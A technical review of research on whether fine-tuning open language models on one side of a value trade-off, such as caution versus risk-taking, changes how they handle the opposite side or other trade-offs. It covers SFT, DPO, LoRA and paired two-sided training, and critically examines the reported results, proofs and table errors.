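# Does training a language model on one value trade-off change how it handles others?

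## What is a value trade-off, and what would count as transfer?

Fine-tuning is extra training on a fairly small set of examples to change how a finished language model behaves. Developers use it to instil values such as honesty or caution. But values conflict, so an example that teaches a model to act on one value often teaches it to set aside another. Researchers have begun to measure how this training affects the way a model handles values that the examples left out. Most of the direct measurements date from 2025 and 2026. They come from open models (models whose weights anyone can download) of 3 to 32 billion parameters, not from the leading commercial systems.

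Suppose an accountant with a permanent job at an insurance company is offered a role running the finances of an eleven-person start-up. The pay is lower, part of it comes in shares that may end up worthless, and the start-up has enough money for fourteen months. She describes this to a language model and asks whether to accept. Advising her to accept would favor risk-taking over risk-aversion, and advising her to stay would do the reverse.

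A value trade-off arises when two values favor different actions in the same situation, and each value is one side of the trade-off. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. A scenario consists of a description and exactly two possible actions. A value is a function that takes the scenario and returns one of the actions, and two values conflict when they return different actions. Whether two values conflict therefore depends on the details of the scenario. If the start-up had offered higher pay and a five-year guarantee, both values would have favored accepting, and the accountant would have faced no trade-off.

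In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) add the condition that both values must be legitimate. In one of their scenarios, a user asks for a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, assuring a company's board that a move to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Doing what the user asked and serving the business well are both reasonable aims. Favoring either value is therefore not an error, and training a model to favor the other changes its priorities without correcting a mistake.

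Such conflicts are common in ordinary use. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sampled 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They found a value tension in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

Researchers usually train a model on a trade-off using response pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with the preferred one marked. For the accountant, one answer advises her to accept and the other advises her to stay, and a researcher who wants a cautious model marks the second. The answers will usually differ in more than caution, since advice to stay may also express loyalty to an employer or concern for family. Poole and Jahanbakhsh allow for this by labelling every answer for all 19 values in a standard psychological scheme, not only for the two values used to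 generate the scenario.

Many papers call a response pair a "preference pair", but *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the phrase for two opposed values, such as risk-taking and risk-aversion. It uses the first meaning when describing a standard training method. Training on "four preference pairs" can therefore mean training on four data points or on four trade-offs with a thousand examples each.

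### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data contain one good answer per prompt. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of that answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The data for a cautious model would contain the accountant's message followed by advice to stay, and would not include the advice to accept.

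Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO minimises this quantity over the response pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log g(y_w) - \beta \log g(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

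Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model that DPO starts from. The ratio $g(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since DPO began. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference between the two terms to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. When $\beta$ is larger, a smaller change is enough to reach the same loss.

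At the start, both ratios equal 1, the difference is zero, and the loss is about 0.69. If "stay" then becomes ten times as probable and "accept" a tenth as probable, the loss falls to about 0.49 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Liu and colleagues use. The pair still changes the model's weights, but less than before, because DPO emphasizes pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model limits drift. DPO needs no separate model to score answers, because Rafailov and colleagues express the score as $\beta \log g(y)$, using the language model's own probabilities.

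DPO on cautious answers explicitly trains the model against the risk-taking answer, while SFT lowers that answer's probability only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one. This difference could matter for transfer.

Either method can change all of a model's weights or train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$ (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). A layer then computes $W_0x + BAx$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins unchanged. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 (the rank that Wang and colleagues use) has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

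The term $BAx$ is part of the calculation for every input, so an adapter trained on job offers is also active when somebody asks about surgery or tax law. Full fine-tuning has the same property. Neither method confines the change to the trained trade-off, so transfer is possible.

### Default choice and instruction-following

When the model receives the accountant's message as she wrote it, its recommendation shows its default choice. When the prompt begins with an instruction to advise as a risk-averse person would, the recommendation shows whether the model can follow a side named in the prompt. Wang and colleagues study this instructed case. They write the named side as an extra input $p$, so that the model's answer $y$ depends on both the scenario $x$ and the side, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, p)$. A model used this way is called preference-conditioned. Liu and colleagues test default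 choice. In one of their test messages, a gardener in Charlotte who has read conflicting advice and has a frost coming wants a yes or no on pruning the roses today. The message names no value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh run their adapters both with and without the values named in the prompt.

Models cannot always follow a named side of a trade-off. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that GPT-4's choices did not change reliably when it was told to be risk-seeking or risk-averse. GPT-4 is old now, but small open models still struggle. On Wang and colleagues' test set of value conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training picked an option that matched the named side 48% of the time for one group of sides and 55% for their opposites. This is close to guessing if the options split about evenly between the sides.

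Suppose a researcher trains a model on caution and then tests it on 100 new scenarios with caution named in the prompt. The model gives the cautious answer 85 times, up from 55 before training. Two different models could produce that score. The table shows invented counts of cautious answers out of 100.

| | Prompt names caution | Prompt names no side | Prompt names risk-taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
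| Before training | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| After, if the default has moved | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| After, if the skill has grown | 85 | 50 | 15 |

The model in the middle row has become cautious and ignores the instruction, while the model in the bottom row follows instructions much better and has no new leaning of its own. We can't distinguish these two cases from the first column alone.

Averaging the scores on both sides helps separate instruction-following from the default choice. Let $c$ be the share of cautious answers when the prompt names caution, and $r$ the share when it names risk-taking. The score on caution is $c$, the score on risk-taking is $1 - r$, and their average is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(c - r)$. A shift that raises $c$ and $r$ equally cancels out. In the invented example, the average falls from 55% to 50% when the default moves and rises to 85% when the skill grows. The average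 is thus evidence about instruction-following, but it can miss a large change in the default choice, which a tester has to measure with prompts that name neither side.

One-sided training data have the same ambiguity. If every prompt names caution and every preferred answer is cautious, a model can fit the data by following the prompt or by always being cautious. Two-sided training repeats each scenario with each side named in turn, so a model that is always cautious fails on half of the examples.

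### What a trained model can be tested on

Transfer is a change that training causes in a value or trade-off the researchers did not train. A change in the trained value, measured on new scenarios, is an on-target effect. The examples below assume a model trained to be cautious about job offers.

| Test target | Example | Positive | Zero | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New scenarios of the same trade-off (on-target effect) | A patient weighs a new operation against a familiar drug | More cautious advice | Same mix of advice | More daring advice |
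| The opposite side | The accountant's message, with risk-taking named in the prompt | "Accept" more often | "Accept" as often as before | "Accept" less often |
| A different trade-off, scored for delayed gratification | A student can take a job now or finish a degree | "Finish" more often | "Finish" as often as before | "Finish" less often |
| Behaviour without a forced choice, scored for caution | The accountant asks for a summary of the contract | More warnings than before | Same summary as before | Fewer warnings than before |

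New scenarios of the same trade-off can vary more than the phrase suggests. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) measures risk-taking separately in five fields, including finance, health and recreation, and reports that models show far more concern about moral and health risks than people do. Risk attitudes can also reverse between gains and losses. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) includes profiles that avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses. If the training scenarios are about job offers, another job offer is an easy test of the on-target effect and a decision about an operation is a harder one. A scenario about cutting losses may involve a different disposition altogether.

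The opposite side of a trade-off also needs careful testing, because when a test forces a choice between two actions and the prompt doesn't name a side, choosing the cautious action more often means choosing the risky one less often. A drop in risk-taking on such a test therefore adds no new information. When the prompt does name a side, the result can't be known in advance. A model trained on cautious answers might get worse at giving bold advice on request, or it might get better because it learned to follow the line that names a side.

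When a model is tested on a different trade-off from the one it was trained on, the sign of the transfer depends on which value the tester scores. If training on caution makes a model advise the student to finish the degree, the same answers show positive transfer to delayed gratification and negative transfer to immediate gratification. Positive transfer means that the model shows more of the tested value, or better follows an instruction to favor a named side, not that its advice is better. A held-out trade-off is one that is absent from the training data and used only for testing.

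Liu and colleagues rescale raw percentages because these are hard to compare when models start from different places. Let $a$ be how well a model's answers fit the tested value before training, from 0 to 1, and $a'$ the same after. If the fit improves, the transfer score is $(a' - a)/(1 - a)$, the share of the gap to a perfect fit that training closed. If it worsens, the score is $(a' - a)/a$. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on delayed gratification scores 0.5. One that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 scores −0.5, and one that never again acts on the value scores −1. A drawback of the rescaling is that the same gain of 0.3 counts for more when the starting point is higher (0.6 to 0.9 scores 0.75). Controls and statistics are needed to determine how large a score must be to be meaningful.

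Testers have no single natural way to measure a model's behaviour when it is not forced to choose between options. They can ask a second model to rate how cautious the first model's free-form advice is, count refusals, or check whether the first model's general knowledge has got worse. These tests come closest to what users would notice, since most people do not present their problems as a choice between two labelled options.

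### Why developers need to know

Developers train a model on a limited list of values and rely on the model to extend it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are such lists, with a good deal of explanation. Liu and colleagues start from a breakdown of the constitution into 211 principles and keep 66 that they can test, which makes 2,145 possible pairs. Zhang and colleagues use a catalogue of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in real conversations. No developer can write training examples for all of the roughly 5.5 million pairs those values make.

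Where the written list leaves a trade-off open, the people who rank answers and the training algorithms have a lot of discretion over how it is settled, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026). In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found signs of such gaps in OpenAI's published specification when they checked five OpenAI models against it. All five models failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed little. The exact rates are uncertain because the three models used as judges agreed with one another only moderately, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five being tested. Problems with the judges are less likely to explain a more than thirteenfold difference.

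A company that trains a model to be careful with people's savings may also change the advice that the model gives students and patients. It could find out by training and testing a model for every combination of values, but Liu and colleagues consider the number of runs prohibitive. They instead try to predict the effect before any training.

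## Does training on one side help or harm the other side?

In the most direct experiment, by Wang and colleagues, training on one side of a trade-off usually harmed the other side, often by more than 20 percentage points. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). On one of the two test sets, Llama improved on both sides whichever side it was trained on, but under a different scoring rule this holds for only one of the two sides.

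### The two test sets

GPT-4o wrote the 4,652 scenarios in the Value Conflict Dilemma dataset (VCD), which cover four trade-offs: risk-taking versus risk-aversion, competition versus collaboration, immediate versus delayed gratification, and intuitive versus analytical decision-making. The generation template required realistic decisions with two to five reasonable options and no mention of the values in the question. GPT-4o also labelled each option with the side it favors. Human annotators checked 200 scenarios, agreed with about 98% of the labels, and confirmed that nearly every option fits only one side.

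The second set, which Wang and colleagues call the Behavioral Question Datasets (BQD), covers hallucination, short-sighted pursuit of reward, and sycophancy. In each, the first side is the fault and the second is the matching virtue. For example, one prompt includes "You hallucinate a lot" and its opposite is an instruction to demand evidence. These are not value trade-offs in the sense Zhang and colleagues require, because hallucinating is not a legitimate aim. BQD is closer to a test of whether a model will play an assigned part. The SFT, DPO and PFT accuracies on it are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests 150 questions per side, few enough that sampling error alone can move a score by about 8 points either way.

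In both sets, the training and test prompts name the side to follow, so the results do not directly show which side a model would choose by default.

### Results of one-sided training

Wang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on about 1,000 examples in which the model picks one option. The table gives percent accuracy on new questions, with the first side before the slash and the second after.

| Test set and model | Before training | After SFT on the first side | After SFT on the second side |
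| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCD, Qwen-3B | 48.3 / 63.5 | 85.3 / 35.3 | 33.7 / 85.6 |
| VCD, Qwen-7B | 57.9 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 58.7 | 34.4 / 80.4 |
| VCD, Llama-8B | 48.3 / 55.5 | 94.2 / 64.4 | 66.6 / 88.3 |
| BQD, Qwen-3B | 64.0 / 56.0 | 46.0 / 31.3 | 36.0 / 48.7 |
| BQD, Qwen-7B | 70.0 / 57.3 | 68.0 / 33.3 | 52.7 / 58.7 |
| BQD, Llama-8B | 84.7 / 58.0 | 99.3 / 32.0 | 48.0 / 94.7 |

Accuracy on the untrained side fell in ten of the twelve runs, by 24 points on average. Both exceptions were Llama runs on VCD. But on BQD, training Llama on the faults cut its accuracy on the virtues from 58% to 32%.

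DPO harmed the untrained side slightly less than SFT did, even though it explicitly trains the model away from the rejected answer. Under DPO, the untrained side fell in the same ten cases as under SFT, by 19 points on average. The comparison is rough, because DPO made ten passes over its data and SFT made three. The two DPO rows for Llama on VCD also look swapped, because as printed, training on either side helped the opposite side more than the trained one. Both sides rose whether or not the rows are swapped.

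### A shifted lean or a lost skill?

These accuracies depend on both the model's lean towards one side and its ability to follow the prompt. We can separate the two because each option is labelled as belonging to one side, so a valid answer that is wrong for one side is right for the other. If a model ignores which side the prompt names, its two accuracies therefore add up to 100% and average 50%, however many options the questions have. For example, random guessing on a scenario with three bold options and two cautious ones scores 60% for the bold side and 40% for the cautious side.

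The next table uses this to calculate the share of answers that favor the trained side in four of the SFT runs, assuming every answer was valid. The last column shows how much naming the side changes that share.

| Run | Prompt names the trained side | Prompt names the other side | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCD, Qwen-3B, first side | 48 → 85 | 36 → 65 | 12 → 21 |
| VCD, Llama-8B, first side | 48 → 94 | 45 → 36 | 4 → 59 |
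| BQD, Llama-8B, first side | 85 → 99 | 42 → 68 | 43 → 31 |
| BQD, Llama-8B, second side | 58 → 95 | 15 → 52 | 43 → 43 |

Qwen-3B's accuracy on the second side fell because it had come to lean heavily towards the first, picking first-side options 65% of the time even when the prompt named the second. It could still follow the prompt, and naming the side made slightly more difference after training than before. Llama, in the last row, is the clearest case of a shifted lean. Its average over the two sides was 71.3% both before and after training, so it lost as much on one side as it gained on the other.

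Llama's answers on VCD barely depended on the named side before training but depended heavily on it afterward. One plausible explanation is that one-sided training taught the model to work out which option fits a described value and return that option. This skill works for either side, although the model didn't need it to fit the one-sided data.

This suggests that one-sided training helps the other side when a model can't yet do the task, and harms it when the model already can. Llama averaged 52% on VCD and 71% on BQD before training, which fits the pattern. Qwen-7B fits too, but Qwen-3B doesn't. It started at 56% on VCD, not far above chance, and mostly learned to favor one side. It could have learned more, since two-sided training later raised it to about 80%. Three models from two families are too few to show what made the difference.

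The apparent positive transfer could also be an effect of answer format. If the scorer could not read many of Llama's original answers, any method that tidied them up would raise accuracy on both sides. The results for contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations without changing its weights, hint at this. Pushing Llama towards the first side raised its VCD accuracy from 48% to 81% on that side, and from 55% to 72% on the other. A fixed push towards one value shouldn't make a model better at following the opposite one. However, Wang and colleagues ran CAA with the evaluation scripts from its own code release, so different scoring may account for part of the rise. They report neither a count of unreadable answers nor a test with no side named, either of which would help to settle the question.

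Format trouble is also the most likely reason for Qwen-3B's odd results on BQD. After training on the first side, its two accuracies add up to only 77%. Either the model did the opposite of what the prompt asked or, more plausibly, it often failed to give a valid choice. Accuracy fell even on the trained side. These two runs look like general damage, so they should not count as evidence of how training on one side affects the other. That leaves eight harmful runs out of ten.

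### Other ways of scoring the same models

Wang and colleagues also asked each model to select every option that fits the named side. An answer gets full credit for exactly the right set, partial credit for an incomplete one, and no credit if it includes any option from the other side. This format is new for the trained models because their training examples only involved picking one option.

Some of the VCD results differ between select-all and pick-one scoring. Training Llama on the first side lowered its select-all score on the second from 48.6% to 34.7%, although its pick-one accuracy rose. Training on the second side still raised Llama's select-all scores on both sides, by 4.7 points on the first and 3.5 on the second. After Qwen-3B was trained on the first side, its select-all score on the second stayed at about 11%, although its pick-one accuracy fell by 28 points.

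Llama's drop after training on the first side makes sense if the model learned both the task and a lean toward that side. It could find the best second-side option more often than before, but when it had to list them all, it may also have included a first-side option, which scores zero. The Qwen-3B result means less because its score had little room to fall. Choosing a random non-empty set of options scores 33% when there is one option per side and 13% when there are two, so a model at 11% is doing no better than chance.

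Select-all scores are also hard to compare with pick-one accuracy because a model loses credit when it lists too few options. If a scenario has two bold and two cautious options and the model always names just one, it can earn at most half the credit, even if its choice is always right. Part of the gap between the two measures may therefore come from incomplete lists, which have little to do with values.

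Ratings of open-ended answers changed much less. On BQD, Llama fell 26 points on the second side, but the rating of its open-ended answers fell only from 8.23 to 8.16. On VCD, Qwen-3B's second-side rating fell from 8.40 to 7.81. One-sided training may do little harm to ordinary advice, or the ratings may not be sensitive enough to detect the harm. Second-side ratings stay between 7.28 and 8.66 for every method and model, which somewhat favors the second explanation.

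The rater was itself a GPT model. Wang and colleagues name GPT-4o and a scale of 1 to 10 in their main text, but GPT-4o-mini and a scale of 0 to 10 in their appendix. Human annotators accepted 83% of a sample of its scores and noticed that it tended to reward fluent writing. Whatever the rater's flaws, we would expect some disagreement between formats. Liu et al., in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, found that models shifted from protective values, such as harmlessness, towards personal ones, such as user autonomy, when open-ended questions replaced multiple choice.

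### Training on both sides at once

Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT) is the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose. Each training example contains one scenario $x$ twice. The first copy names one side, $p^+$, and has the answer $y^+$ that fits it; the second names the opposite side, $p^-$, and has the answer $y^-$. The loss adds the two together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PFT}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_+\,\ell(x, p^+, y^+) + \lambda_-\,\ell(x, p^-, y^-)\big], \qquad \ell(x,p,y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, p)$$

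The weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ set how much each side counts. In the example of the accountant with the start-up offer, the first term is small when the model gives "accept" a high probability under a prompt that favors risk-taking. The second is small when the model gives "stay" a high probability under a prompt that favors caution.

A short calculation shows why this removes the shortcut. Suppose the answer is either "accept" or "stay", both weights are 1, and $q$ is the probability of "accept". A model that ignores the named side has the same $q$ in both copies, so its loss is $-\log q - \log(1-q)$. Its minimum is $2\log 2$, about 1.39, at $q = 0.5$. A model that uses the named side and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in each copy has a loss of about 0.21. In one-sided training, the loss is just $-\log q$, which a model can bring close to zero by always advising her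 to accept.

Wang and colleagues varied the two weights on Qwen-3B. The model did poorly when either weight was zero, but even a small weight considerably improved the side it applied to. Select-all accuracy was highest with both weights at 1. A developer who mainly wants one side may therefore need to put only a modest weight on the other to limit the damage.

Training Llama on both sides lowered its scores only slightly compared with using adapters that each specialised in one side. With ordinary SFT on two-sided data, it scored 98.7% and 94.7% on the two sides of BQD, compared with 99.3% and 94.7% for the specialised adapters. On VCD, it scored about 4 to 5 points lower per side than the specialised adapters.

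### One joint update or two alternating ones

The two terms can enter training in two ways. A joint update computes both gradients at the current weights $\theta$ and takes one step. With learning rate $\eta$, and $g_+$ and $g_-$ for the gradients of the two losses, the new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \theta - \eta\,(\lambda_+ g_+ + \lambda_- g_-)$$

Alternating updates take the first side's step, arrive at $\theta' = \theta - \eta\lambda_+ g_+$, and then compute the second side's gradient there. The first step has changed the slope that the second one meets. To first order, the change depends on $H_-$, the matrix of second derivatives of the second side's loss:

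$$g_-(\theta') \approx g_-(\theta) - \eta\lambda_+ H_-\, g_+$$

Putting this into the second step gives

$$\theta_{\text{alt}} \approx \theta - \eta\,(\lambda_+ g_+ + \lambda_- g_-) + \eta^2 \lambda_+\lambda_-\, H_-\, g_+$$

The last term is the difference between alternating and joint training, up to terms in $\eta^3$. Training on the second side first changes this term to $\eta^2\lambda_+\lambda_- H_+ g_-$, so the order of the examples affects only alternating training.

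This term isn't clearly harmful, although Wang and colleagues treat it as interference between the two sides. If the order is random, its average is half of $\eta^2\lambda_+\lambda_-(H_- g_+ + H_+ g_-)$, and the bracket is the gradient of the inner product $g_+ \cdot g_-$. The term therefore moves the weights towards places where the two gradients are more aligned, which is arguably what a trainer would want. It is also probably small, because the learning rate was 0.00005. In a direction shared by both gradients, the curvature would have to be about 2,000 for the term to reach a tenth of the first side's step. This all assumes plain gradient descent, but the optimisers normally used for language models rescale each step.

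### Does PFT beat ordinary two-sided training?

The table compares pick-one accuracy in percent, averaged over the two sides.

| Test set and model | Before training | Two-sided SFT | Two-sided DPO | PFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCD, Qwen-3B | 55.9 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 85.1 |
| VCD, Qwen-7B | 66.0 | 59.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| VCD, Llama-8B | 51.9 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 88.9 |
| BQD, Qwen-3B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 69.7 |
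| BQD, Qwen-7B | 63.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 | 77.3 |
| BQD, Llama-8B | 71.3 | 96.7 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

Two-sided data helped under every method. Two-sided DPO had a higher average than either one-sided DPO run in all six rows, and two-sided SFT beat both one-sided SFT runs in five. PFT had the best average in five rows and tied with SFT in the sixth. The 96.67% that Wang and colleagues give as their top accuracy comes from that sixth row.

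The margin over SFT is hard to explain, because PFT uses the same loss as SFT on two-sided data. Wang and colleagues list batches of four examples accumulated over four steps, so each SFT update combines at least 16 examples. If they shuffled the data, only about one update in 33,000 would contain examples from just one side, so ordinary SFT was already close to a joint update. Yet on BQD, SFT made Qwen-3B 8 points worse than before training, while PFT made it almost 10 points better.

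PFT's training answers included written explanations, and the SFT baseline's probably didn't. Wang and colleagues describe the two methods' training settings as shared, but don't state whether the baseline learned from explanations. They found that it made little difference whether ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek wrote PFT's explanations. Their tables have one figure per cell and no error bars, so variation between runs could account for the smaller margins.

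Wang and colleagues report that PFT kept its lead over one-sided training until the number of examples dropped from 1,000 to around 650. In an earlier version, *Personalization Under Value Conflict*, which they submitted to ICLR 2026 and withdrew, they put the reduction in data at about 40%. But if each PFT example contains both copies of a scenario, as the loss implies, 650 examples contain 1,300 answers, and PFT may not reduce the amount of data.

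Several printed averages don't match their columns. For two-sided DPO on Qwen-3B, the select-all scores of 41.13% and 39.62% average 40.38%, but the table has 35.17%. The correct figure cuts PFT's lead from 9.6 points to 4.4. Two CAA rows for Qwen-3B on BQD show an average of 69.18% where the columns give 59.0%, which makes CAA look almost as good as PFT. The abstract gives 8.69 as the highest open-ended score, although two-sided DPO reached 8.93. It also reports a 44.76% improvement in matching individual users, but in the results tables that number appears only as PFT's select-all accuracy on Qwen-3B. These errors don't affect the pick-one accuracies for one-sided training, which are taken directly from the columns.

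Writing the desired trait into the training prompt predates PFT. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes SteerLM, a method that fine-tunes a model on answers together with ratings of their attributes, and notes that the original version doesn't explicitly enforce a match between the model's answers and the requested attributes. Two-sided data encourage this match by pairing the same scenario with opposite answers.

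Tests can overstate how well such models perform if the training and test prompts use the same wording. *Steerable by Design* (2026) notes this advantage for one of its own baselines, a 2.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 361,018 conversations whose instructions came from the same template as the test instructions. PFT may have the same advantage, because its training and test prompts draw on one fixed set of value descriptions. High accuracy with the standard descriptions doesn't guarantee that the model would recognize a request for risk-taking in a message like "I've played it safe for ten years and I'm sick of it."

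## Does training on one trade-off improve a different one?

Wang and colleagues found that training on one trade-off did "not generalize well" to others. They trained on 1,000 examples from a single trade-off in VCD, their value-conflict dataset, and tested on all four of its trade-offs. This gave the highest accuracy on the trained trade-off. Mixed training, which combines examples from all four, gave more even results, though accuracy on each was sometimes slightly lower.

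The size of the transfer is unclear. Wang and colleagues present the comparison as a chart, and they don't give accuracies or name the model when they discuss it. The chart also compares single-trade-off training with mixed training, whereas transfer is a change from the untrained model. Suppose an untrained model scores 52% on immediate versus delayed gratification, and mixed training raises this to 85%. A model trained only on risk would be well below the mixed model at either 60% or 45%, but the first score would show positive transfer of 8 points and the second would show negative transfer of 7.

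### What mixed training shows

Wang and colleagues conclude that mixed training lets a model "capture shared structures across preferences". They made a similar claim in the abstract of their withdrawn ICLR version. They removed it from the 2026 abstract but kept it in the discussion.

The results from mixed training don't show that training on one trade-off improves another, because every trade-off in the test was also in the training mix. They show that one model can learn four trade-offs, but it could do so with a separate rule for each, since each prompt describes the side to follow in fixed wording. One rule might link the description of risk-aversion to options with a guaranteed income, and another might link the description of collaboration to options that involve the team. Neither rule would help with the other trade-off. An adapter is large enough to learn such rules, since Llama's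 has about 6.8 million trainable parameters at the settings Wang and colleagues used.

If the trade-offs shared structure, some of what the model learned about one would help with another. For example, it might learn that risk-aversion and delayed gratification both tend to favor whatever protects a person's position five years from now. Training on risk should then improve its answers about gratification. The single-trade-off runs tested for this benefit, and the poor carry-over is evidence against Wang and colleagues' conclusion.

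### How many examples were in the mix?

According to the chart's caption, the mixed runs used 1,000 or 4,000 examples per trade-off. Four trade-offs at 4,000 each would need 16,000 examples, but VCD has only 4,652 scenarios, some of which must be kept for testing. Even counting each scenario twice, once per side, gives only 9,304. Wang and colleagues may have repeated examples or generated more, but a simpler explanation is that 1,000 and 4,000 were the totals, which would mean 250 or 1,000 examples per trade-off.

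Wang and colleagues report that the smaller mix matched single-trade-off training on average accuracy. If that mix had 1,000 examples per trade-off, this shows only that one adapter can replace four. If it had 250, the model did about as well with a quarter of the data on each trade-off, so the examples from the other trade-offs may have helped. Their data-size test makes such help more plausible, because PFT lost its lead over one-sided training at around 650 examples. This would be evidence that the trade-offs share something, though what they share could be as simple as the answer format.

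Even then, we would need to know which trade-offs the average covers. If each single-trade-off model is scored only on the trade-off it was trained on, matching the average is a good result for the mixed model. If the average also includes the three trade-offs each of those models never trained on, the mixed model has only matched models that do badly on most of the test.

### Does the theory predict transfer?

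Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that PFT should generalise to "unseen or mixed preferences". They treat each description of a value as a point $p$ in a space, and the descriptions used in training as anchors. Two quantities then limit how badly the model can do at any other point. One is $\varepsilon$, the greatest distance from any point of interest to its nearest anchor. The other is $L_p$, the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. With $M$ anchors and $n$ examples for each, the bound is

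$$R(p) \le \max_i \hat{R}(p_i) + L_p\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R(p)$ is the expected loss on new scenarios and $\hat{R}(p_i)$ is the average loss on the examples for anchor $p_i$. The bound assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For eight anchors (both sides of four trade-offs), 1,000 examples each and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.05, so the prediction for an untrained value depends mainly on $L_p\,\varepsilon$.

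The argument does not show that $\varepsilon$ is small for a held-out trade-off. Pairing opposite sides helps with the points between them, since every point on the line from risk-taking to risk-aversion is within half the line's length of one end. That covers a request for moderate caution, but not one about honesty. The "unseen preferences" in *One Model for All* (2026) are new weightings of objectives that the model trained on, and the paper describes the test as interpolation. Performance held up on four random sets of these weightings, but this doesn't show how the model would handle a new objective.

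Wang and colleagues also argue that PFT lowers $L_p$, but successful two-sided training should raise it. Suppose that, in the example of the accountant with the start-up offer, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 whichever side the prompt names. Its loss on "accept" is about 0.11 when the prompt names risk-taking and 2.30 when it names caution. A model that ignores the named side has the same loss in both cases. Learning to follow the prompt therefore makes the loss more sensitive to the description.

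The proof has another gap because it compares the loss at a new point with the loss at its nearest anchor as if both had the same scenarios and correct answers. A footnote states that this needs an extra assumption and notes that the two sides in PFT share their scenarios. Different trade-offs in VCD have different scenarios, so this reasoning doesn't extend to a held-out trade-off.

### Leaving one trade-off out

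A direct test would train a model on three trade-offs, test it on the fourth, and repeat this until each had been left out once. Training on three trade-offs could succeed where training on one failed. A model trained only on job offers and investments can do well in training with a rule about money and uncertainty, but a model trained on three varied trade-offs is more likely to learn something general.

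The table shows invented results for three possibilities. Each figure is percent accuracy on the held-out trade-off, averaged over prompts that name each side. The untrained model scores 52% on every trade-off, and direct training would raise each score to 89%. These two figures are close to Llama's VCD averages before training and after PFT.

| What the model learned from the other three | Risk held out | Competition held out | Gratification held out | Decision style held out |
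| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate rule for each trade-off | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| How to match an option to any description | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Structure shared by some of the values | 76 | 53 | 75 | 60 |

An even gain, as in the middle row, would be useful to a developer but would be weak evidence about values, because training the model to pick "the option that involves travel" might produce the same gain. The uneven pattern in the bottom row would be better evidence of shared structure, especially if researchers had predicted which trade-offs would improve. They would also need to repeat the test without naming a side, to see whether the model's default choices had changed.

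The middle row is a realistic possibility, because one-sided training improved Llama on both sides of VCD. *RobotValues* (2026) provides related evidence from Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes images as well as text. The model was fine-tuned to choose a household robot's action according to a value named in the prompt, and its accuracy rose from 32% to 78%. On an outside benchmark, where it had to pick the response that fits a named value, its accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%. The transfer score, which rescales each gain by the room left for improvement, is 0.68 for the robot task and 0.11 for the outside benchmark.

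The same fine-tuning also slightly improved a survey measure, from 0.215 to 0.281. This measure scores whether naming a value shifts the model's ratings in the same direction as it shifts people's. Both outside tests change the type of question as well as the setting, so the small gains may understate how much the training would help with a new trade-off in the original format.

### Trade-offs that share a value

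VCD's four trade-offs don't share any values. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) built three trade-offs that each share a value with the other two: honesty versus justice, justice versus autonomy, and autonomy versus honesty. If training a model to put honesty above justice strengthens honesty in general, the model should also put honesty above autonomy more often.

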